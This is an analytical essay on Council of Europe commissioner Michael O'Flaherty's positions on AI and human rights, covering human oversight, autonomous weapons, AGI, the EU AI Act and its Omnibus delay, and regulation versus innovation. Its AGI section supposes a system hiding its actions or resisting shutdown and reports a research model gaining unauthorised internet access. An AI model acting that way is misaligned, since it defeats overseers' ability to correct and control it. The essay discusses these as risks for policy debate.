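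The child then needs a way to correct the file. The Agency had studied this in *Under Watchful Eyes* (2018), its report on biometrics in EU databases. In a 2019 summary of that research, the Agency wrote that people still lacked awareness of how to see, correct or delete their data, and that very few lawyers specialised in such cases.

O'Flaherty also feared that lawmakers would define AI so narrowly that border databases, which he called "very basic AI", would go unregulated. His worry is sensible, because the harm to the child does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

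O'Flaherty isn't hostile to technology at borders, however. Five days before his Dublin speech in September 2023, he had been on Lampedusa, the Italian island where large numbers of asylum seekers were arriving. He told his Dublin audience that the situation was "dreadful", but that it was "deeply impressive" how AI-driven technology helped the authorities and civil society to cope. He did not say which technology he had seen or what it did with people's data, so his praise is not evidence of the system's merits. By his own standards, somebody should have tested it first, especially as people who have just come off a boat are in no position to refuse.

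### Why a human in charge may not be in control

O'Flaherty proposes human oversight as a remedy for many of these dangers, but a person who approves a machine's decisions does not necessarily control them. In the Metropolitan Police's trials, an officer had to judge each alert before anyone stopped the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who evaluated six of the trials, counted 42 alerts that officers could assess. The officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person, so human review helped but let through almost as many mistakes as it caught.

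One likely reason is that reviewers defer to the software. A reviewer who overrules it must justify the decision and takes the blame if the software was right, so agreeing is quicker and safer. The problem came up at a consultation of AI experts that O'Flaherty chaired in May 2025. The Council of Europe's *The Human Line* (2025), the chairperson's summary published by his office, records the discussion rather than his own views. It describes military systems whose supervisors trust the technology more than their own judgement, so that decisions to harm people "may go unchallenged".

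People can also become fond of machines. O'Flaherty opened both the Dublin and Paris speeches by describing his first robot lawnmower, which he watched for half an hour until he felt sorry for it and had to stop himself from patting it. In Paris he also described a man who took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot had become his confidant and fed his anxiety about the climate. The consultation's report warns that bereaved people, children and the elderly may form strong attachments to chatbots built to seem human. Someone who treats a system as a friend may be slow to doubt it. But this evidence concerns people looking for company rather than officials checking benefit claims, so deference is the better-supported reason to distrust human oversight.

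O'Flaherty has called for oversight that is "smart, empowered, and enabled". This probably means that overseers must understand the system and have the authority, time and information to overrule it. That fits his demand in Paris that supervisory bodies have skills, resources and experts in all human rights. The London officers had the authority to ignore an alert, and often did, but they had to decide before the person walked away.

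His formula is much better than merely requiring that a human be involved, but an organisation that takes it seriously will lose some of the efficiency for which it bought the software. If the software makes a thousand decisions an hour, one reviewer has under four seconds for each, so the organisation must hire more reviewers or slow the software down.

### Judges and machines

In October 2024 O'Flaherty told a law conference in Dublin that putting AI instead of humans at the centre of judicial decisions would have "frankly terrifying" consequences. The Irish Times, which reported the remark, also quoted Ireland's attorney general, Rossa Fanning. Fanning accepted that AI could analyse thousands of past sentences and work out where a new one should fall. But people in court expect someone to listen to their story and use humane judgement, and Fanning thought "something very essential" would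 be lost without this.

The strength of Fanning's argument is that it does not depend on the machine making mistakes. A defendant may reasonably want to hear reasons from a person who is accountable for them, even if software would have reached the same sentence. The argument is less persuasive for small debt claims. Many people would prefer a quick and accurate answer to a sympathetic hearing three years later, and the Convention guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time.

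Neither man wanted to keep AI out of the courts. Fanning welcomed its help in compiling data and finding documents, and all the speakers stressed that AI had benefits. Harder cases include a judge signing a judgment that software drafted. A human is still at the centre, but the judge's role could become a formality if the judge defers to the software.

### Autonomous weapons

O'Flaherty's most urgent demand for human control concerns war. On 13 November 2026 the Council of Europe published his statement "the time to disarm AI is now", which opens with a dystopia in which algorithmic profiling turns target selection into a "factory of targets". According to the Hungarian news report *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), he said that autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without human intervention, were already in use, and that these systems can be opaque and unpredictable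 and may rely on outdated or biased data. He also warned that technology developed for war can return to civilian life and be used to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

"Disarm" is a stronger word than O'Flaherty's proposals justify. Pope Leo XIV had used it earlier, and Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, argues for taking the pope literally on autonomous weapons. O'Flaherty conceded that AI-assisted systems, used responsibly, can help protect civilians and reduce military casualties. He asked for regulation that keeps humans in meaningful control of the use of force and accountable for it.

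Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had gone further in September. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that he called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, and was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. Such reports are hard to verify because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose its target. As late as August, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). O'Flaherty was therefore more confident than they were when he said the weapons were already in use. The case for rules does not depend on his claim, since rules are easier to agree before armies rely on a weapon.

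O'Flaherty timed his appeal for a Geneva meeting of the states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Three days after the agreement, Red Cross president Spoljaric (2026) insisted in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

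The outcome in Geneva was the start of a process, but not yet the legal principle O'Flaherty had asked for. Much also depends on how "meaningful" control is interpreted. A soldier who has ten seconds to approve each target on a software-generated list is formally in control but has little chance of noticing a mistake.

### Artificial general intelligence

Human control would be hardest to maintain over artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. In Paris in January 2025, O'Flaherty said he hoped that machines enslaving humans would remain science fiction, but said that progress towards AGI should frighten anyone who cares about humanity. Some scientists wanted an absolute ban. He thought it "premature to form a view" on a ban, but said the issue needed to be followed "very closely indeed".

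The report of the May 2025 consultation is much more dismissive. According to the Council of Europe, fears that AGI could cause extinction distract from present problems, and Europe's existing rules are "sufficiently robust" to deal with any technology that might count as AGI. O'Flaherty has endorsed a weaker version of the second claim. In *The human line* (2025), the Council of Europe announcement that accompanied the report, he did not mention AGI, but he called the current European framework "robust" and said the immediate challenge was to implement it.

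The report's position that European AI rules are sufficient for AGI is hard to defend even on its own terms. The report names loss of human control as one of the most notable risks of AGI in the same paragraph, and describes a lack of responsible oversight in the military and security sectors in the next. European AI rules largely exclude those sectors, which O'Flaherty himself regrets, and rules that don't apply to an army can't be sufficient for its use of AGI.

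There is also little evidence for the claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about harms such as bias and disinformation. Politicians have less time than survey respondents and may behave differently, but anyone who claims that one concern crowds out the other should have to provide evidence.

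An even better reply, from people who take loss of control seriously, is that a legal duty of human oversight works only if the overseers can tell what a system is doing and stop it. A system that is more capable than its overseers, and that pursues goals they did not intend, might hide its actions or resist being switched off. Human rights law relies heavily on remedies after a violation, and no court can provide one after a catastrophe that nobody survives. This argument holds even if extinction is unlikely, as long as there is a credible chance that oversight will fail where the failure can't be undone. States already have a duty under the right to life to guard against known dangers, so this concern belongs within human rights law. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that Türk, whose office is at the centre of the UN's human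 rights system, has called for agreed limits on advanced AI.

Events since the consultation have strengthened this reply. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it put the figure at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, mostly for software work. A supervisor can't follow every step of such a task without losing most of the time the AI saves.

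Human control has also failed in a small way. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company could stop the work and add safeguards, so humans stayed in charge. But the incident makes it hard to call loss of control a distraction from the "real challenges", which is how the consultation's report describes fears of extinction.

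O'Flaherty's caution in January 2025 now looks more justified than the consultation's confidence, although "premature" is harder to defend as an answer than it was then. He also said in Paris that the stronger democracy and the rule of law are, the less need there will be to consider bans. That is plausible for misuse by governments, which courts and elections can restrain, but much less so for a system that its own developers cannot control. The companies closest to building such a system are American and Chinese, outside the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights.

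## What he wants from AI regulation, and what the law has delivered

O'Flaherty has been fairly specific about the gaps that new AI rules should fill. In London in December 2025, O'Flaherty told parliamentarians that effective regulation must meet seven requirements:

1. It has the right scope, with a wide definition of AI that takes in public bodies, companies, and security and military uses.
2. It covers every risk to people's well-being, with the human rights treaties as the "roadmap".
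3. Somebody tests each system's effects on rights throughout its life.
4. Regulators have strong mandates, enough money and the expertise to judge risks to all human rights.
5. People whose rights a system violates have a remedy, and know about it.
6. Humans stay in control.
7. Overseers can see enough of an algorithm to check it.

The list O'Flaherty gave in Dublin in 2023 ended with continuous dialogue and a call to challenge the claim that regulation stifles innovation, but did not include human control.

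O'Flaherty said lawmakers had so far "more or less achieved" a wide definition, but were "not so good" at covering companies and "bad" at covering security and military uses. The table compares his requirements with the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, both from 2024.

| Requirement | AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers companies and public bodies, but not military or national security uses | Each state chooses how to cover companies; excludes defence and lets states exempt national security |
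| All human rights | Yes, but most duties apply only to high-risk systems | Yes |
| Lifelong testing | Developers test and monitor high-risk systems; some users must assess effects on rights | States must ensure that someone assesses risks repeatedly |
| Strong regulators | National authorities and an EU AI Office, with power to fine | Each state needs independent oversight; no international court |
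| Remedies | A right to complain and, for some decisions, to an explanation | States must provide effective remedies |
| Human control | Required for high-risk systems | Requires "oversight" suited to the risk |
| Transparency | Documents for regulators and a public register of many systems | Requires transparency suited to the risk |

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023. Four months before the proposal, the Agency had recommended that lawmakers consider mandatory impact assessments. The Commission's draft did not require organisations that use AI to assess its effects on rights. Parliament added this duty in 2023, and the final law contains a narrower version. Many campaigners and academics had also asked for such assessments, so the duty can't be credited to the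 Agency or to O'Flaherty.

O'Flaherty gave his Dublin speech in the last months of the negotiations. He asked for a wide definition of AI, rules that bind small companies too, and regulators who employ human rights specialists. He also wanted testing where a system is used, because a test "on the day it leaves the factory" can't show what happens later.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but need testing, documentation and human oversight. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, policing, migration control or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and most other AI is subject to few or no requirements. General-purpose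 models, which can do many tasks, have separate rules.

The Act defines AI as a system that "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. Ebers (2024) considers this overly broad. In the Paris speech, published by the Council of Europe, O'Flaherty thought the definition wide enough to capture most of what matters. But a database that only stores a child's wrong age does not infer anything, and neither does a benefits program that follows fixed rules, so the Act does not cover part of the "very basic AI" he had worried about in Dublin. AI systems in the EU's big border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were introduced before August 2027.

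The fundamental rights impact assessment is the part of the Act closest to what the Agency wanted. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then notify the regulator. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. O'Flaherty said in Paris that the Act requires such testing "with a few exceptions", but this understates the exceptions, which include most private employers, even those that use software to reject job applicants.

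The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. To use these exceptions, a country must pass a law, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. These rules are close to the limits the Agency suggested in 2019. But the ban doesn't cover searches of pictures taken earlier, the method Russian police apparently used to first identify Nikolay Glukhin. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and requires a link to a crime. Police could therefore photograph a march and argue that they searched the pictures afterwards, although the Act counts searches made after a short delay as live use.

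None of these rules applies to AI that a government uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to security services, but they don't have to do the testing or keep the documents that would help someone prove a violation.

Remedies are also weak. The Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some decisions, but it gives them no right to compensation. O'Flaherty said in Paris that he appreciated the EU's ongoing work on remedies. Less than two weeks later, the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case.

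### The Framework Convention and HUDERIA

The Framework Convention could reach much further than the AI Act, because countries outside Europe can join. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records two signatories' choices. The EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but has not specified them in its declaration.

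The treaty excludes national defence altogether. States may also exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international human rights law.

O'Flaherty uses this flexibility in two incompatible ways. He complained in Paris that the new rules only partially cover the private sector, but later in the same speech he cited the "very wide margin" that the treaty leaves states as proof that European regulation isn't suffocating. Leaving so much to governments does make the treaty unlikely to suffocate anyone, but it also means the treaty may protect few people from companies.

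HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, is meant to help with the testing he wants. Suppose a benefits agency is considering software that scores claimants for fraud. The agency first examines the setting, including whether AI is a suitable solution. It consults the people the software would affect. It then estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. It plans how to prevent or repair these harms, and it repeats the assessment as the system changes.

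That is much more concrete than the human rights "rhetoric" O'Flaherty complained about in Dublin. But HUDERIA is voluntary, and an agency that has already decided to buy the software can fill in the forms to support that decision. In London he said the method "deserves to be better known and needs to be used", which suggests that few organisations were using it a year after its adoption.

He was also blunt about the treaty, saying that it "comes to nothing until it is ratified". It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth, according to the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but in late June the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification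 counts towards the five but not the three. Because the EU also acts for its 27 member states on this treaty, the three will probably have to come from non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Ukraine or Albania.

### The AI Omnibus

The EU postponed the AI Act's most important duties before they began. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify digital law. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

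| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and benefits | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay also moves the fundamental rights impact assessment to December 2027. A public authority that starts using a benefits system before then has until August 2030 to comply, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly. Hiring software that a company puts on the market before the December 2027 deadline may never have to comply, unless someone changes it significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, points out that this gives developers a reason to release systems early.

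In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the EU justifies the delay by citing late technical standards, national authorities that were set up late, and a significant rise in costs if the duties had started on time. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the authorities matter more, because companies can comply without the voluntary standards but the law needs somebody to enforce it. Because governments were slow to set up regulators, people affected by AI now have to wait for protection. O'Flaherty had warned in Dublin that it had "not yet dawned" on those designing the system how demanding oversight would be.

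Although the Omnibus is partly deregulation, since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This eases the conflict with privacy law that the Agency noted in 2018. EDRi fears the change will make the use of such data routine. That is a fair worry about systems outside the high-risk category, because regulators will rarely look at them.

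### The November 2025 consultation and his warning

O'Flaherty had discussed the coming changes with eight experts from civil society organisations in Paris on 6 and 7 November 2025. The Council of Europe's *Governing generative AI* (2026) summarises their views, with a disclaimer that these are not necessarily his. The participants thought the best response to corporate influence was to enforce existing law. They said companies were pausing reforms because they expected the rules to change, and had cut staff working on safety and human rights. They also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and access for independent researchers to the data that AI systems use.

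The report criticises details of the Omnibus proposal, which the Commission published twelve days after the meeting ended. These criticisms presumably draw on leaked drafts or were added later. No company took part in the meeting, so the report is good evidence of what campaigners feared but not of how companies were behaving.

When his office announced the report on 17 March 2026, O'Flaherty warned that, without care, the push to deregulate could send a "disastrous message that human rights are secondary", according to the Council of Europe. He added that "simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards". He also said that funders were abandoning the organisations that defend the public interest while others spent millions on lobbying.

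The final text weakened the law less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had wanted to end the registration requirement for systems that work in high-risk areas but that their developers consider harmless. Developers must still register these systems, though with less information. The proposal would also have shifted the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments. Under the final text, companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Human oversight depends on that understanding. Many groups had lobbied on these points, and there is no evidence that O'Flaherty's statement changed the outcome.

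### Human rights institutions as AI watchdogs

Regulators need people who understand all human rights, so O'Flaherty thinks national human rights institutions should have a formal role, a solution he calls "an easy one". These are public but independent bodies, such as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. In London he praised Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark for giving them this role. In Paris he added that these institutions are good at reaching marginalised communities and can advise victims on going to court.

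This is harder than he suggests, because lawyers who know the Convention thoroughly may be unable to tell whether a developer's test for bias is any good. Participants in the November consultation also said that human rights bodies were receiving new duties without the resources to carry them out.

The Omnibus also changed how these bodies get documents. Under the original Article 77 of the AI Act, an equality body investigating hiring software could demand the documents that the Act requires, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The equality body must now ask the regulator, which has to get the documents from the company if necessary and hand them over "without undue delay". The old and new wording appear together in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

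EDRi objects that this adds friction and weakens independent oversight. It probably does, especially where the regulator is understaffed or reluctant to challenge the police. But the new wording covers "any information or documentation", whereas the old power covered only documents about listed high-risk uses. Rights bodies that can question companies directly under other laws also keep that power, so they may lose little. The others now depend on the regulator, and the law sets no fixed deadline for a reply.

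### Does regulation stifle innovation?

O'Flaherty's position on whether regulation stifles innovation has hardened. In Dublin he challenged his opponents to prove that it does, in Paris he was "far from convinced", and in London he said it was "simply not true", which is much harder to defend than his Dublin position.

O'Flaherty relies mainly on Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. He says Bradford accepts that Europe lags behind the United States but blames fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk, restrictive immigration policies and the lack of a digital single market. The timing supports this view in the case of the AI Act, because the Act's main duties have never applied and so can't have caused the gap.

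Although this explains why Europe is behind, it doesn't show that regulation does no harm. A start-up that struggles to raise money can also struggle to pay for compliance. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation as well as fragmented markets and scarce capital. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* cites the report's warning that excessively dense rules could deter investment. According to Project DISCO, an industry association's blog, the report also said that uncertainty about EU rules could exclude European companies from early AI innovations.

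The best evidence against O'Flaherty concerns the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the regulation drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the number of new ones. The study makes it hard to maintain that regulation never reduces innovation, although some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, and their disappearance may have been what lawmakers intended.

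The costs of complying with the AI Act have only been forecast. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a developer would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply with the requirements. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Human oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates predate the Act's final text and don't account for companies that stay out of the European market. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur who wouldn't sell a personalised teaching tool in Europe, in the belief that it would soon be illegal there. The Act allows such tools but classes them as high-risk. This is only one anecdote, but people who misunderstand a complicated law can be deterred as effectively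 as if it banned their product.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar at Nova School of Law in Portugal, also complains mainly about complexity. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Omnibus changed the AI Act's dates but did not fix most of its faults. Standards are unfinished and have to suit sectors as different as health care and policing. Few organisations can carry out the required checks under several EU laws at once. Companies that test products under a regulator's supervision, in a "sandbox", are protected from fines but not from liability for harm. This uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", usually big ones.

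Raposo thinks the Act emphasised rights at the expense of innovation, but doesn't measure this effect. The criticism of the Act's complexity is more persuasive, and O'Flaherty should welcome it, since he asked in London for "regulatory coherence". This criticism is compatible with protecting people, and the University of Oslo (2022) reported that Raposo had also criticised the draft Act for failing to safeguard the rights of those affected.

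China is O'Flaherty's weakest example. He called its AI industry the most regulated on Earth and one of the most creative. Chinese companies do make excellent models, which disproves the idea that regulation always stifles innovation. But nobody knows how they would have fared with fewer rules, and state support may have offset the burden of regulation. More importantly, China's rules do not protect human rights. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", which means censorship. The industry's success under these rules therefore doesn't show how impact assessments, independent regulators or a right to sue the state would affect innovation.

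He also argued that people will prefer AI they can trust, citing Ada Lovelace Institute research that found the British public demands safe and well-regulated AI. This demand is a good democratic reason to regulate, but it doesn't show that regulated products will outcompete others, because people who tell a pollster they want strict rules may still choose the cheapest or most capable chatbot.

O'Flaherty ridiculed self-regulation by asking his audience at the British Parliament to imagine Henry Ford telling Parliament in 1900 that cars needed no rules of the road. The comparison works against leaving companies to regulate themselves, since traffic did need rules, but some of the early ones were terrible. In 1865 Parliament passed a law that required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, and limited its speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in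 towns. Parliament freed light vehicles from these restrictions only in 1896.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses pharmaceuticals and aviation to argue that robust regulation often helps innovation. Medicines are a better comparison than cars, because their regulators demand evidence before a product reaches the public. Drug trials are slow and expensive, and delay some useful treatments, yet few people would abolish them. O'Flaherty could defend AI regulation in the same way. The first reason he gave for regulation in London was that states have a legal duty to protect people, and that duty remains even if protecting them means less innovation.
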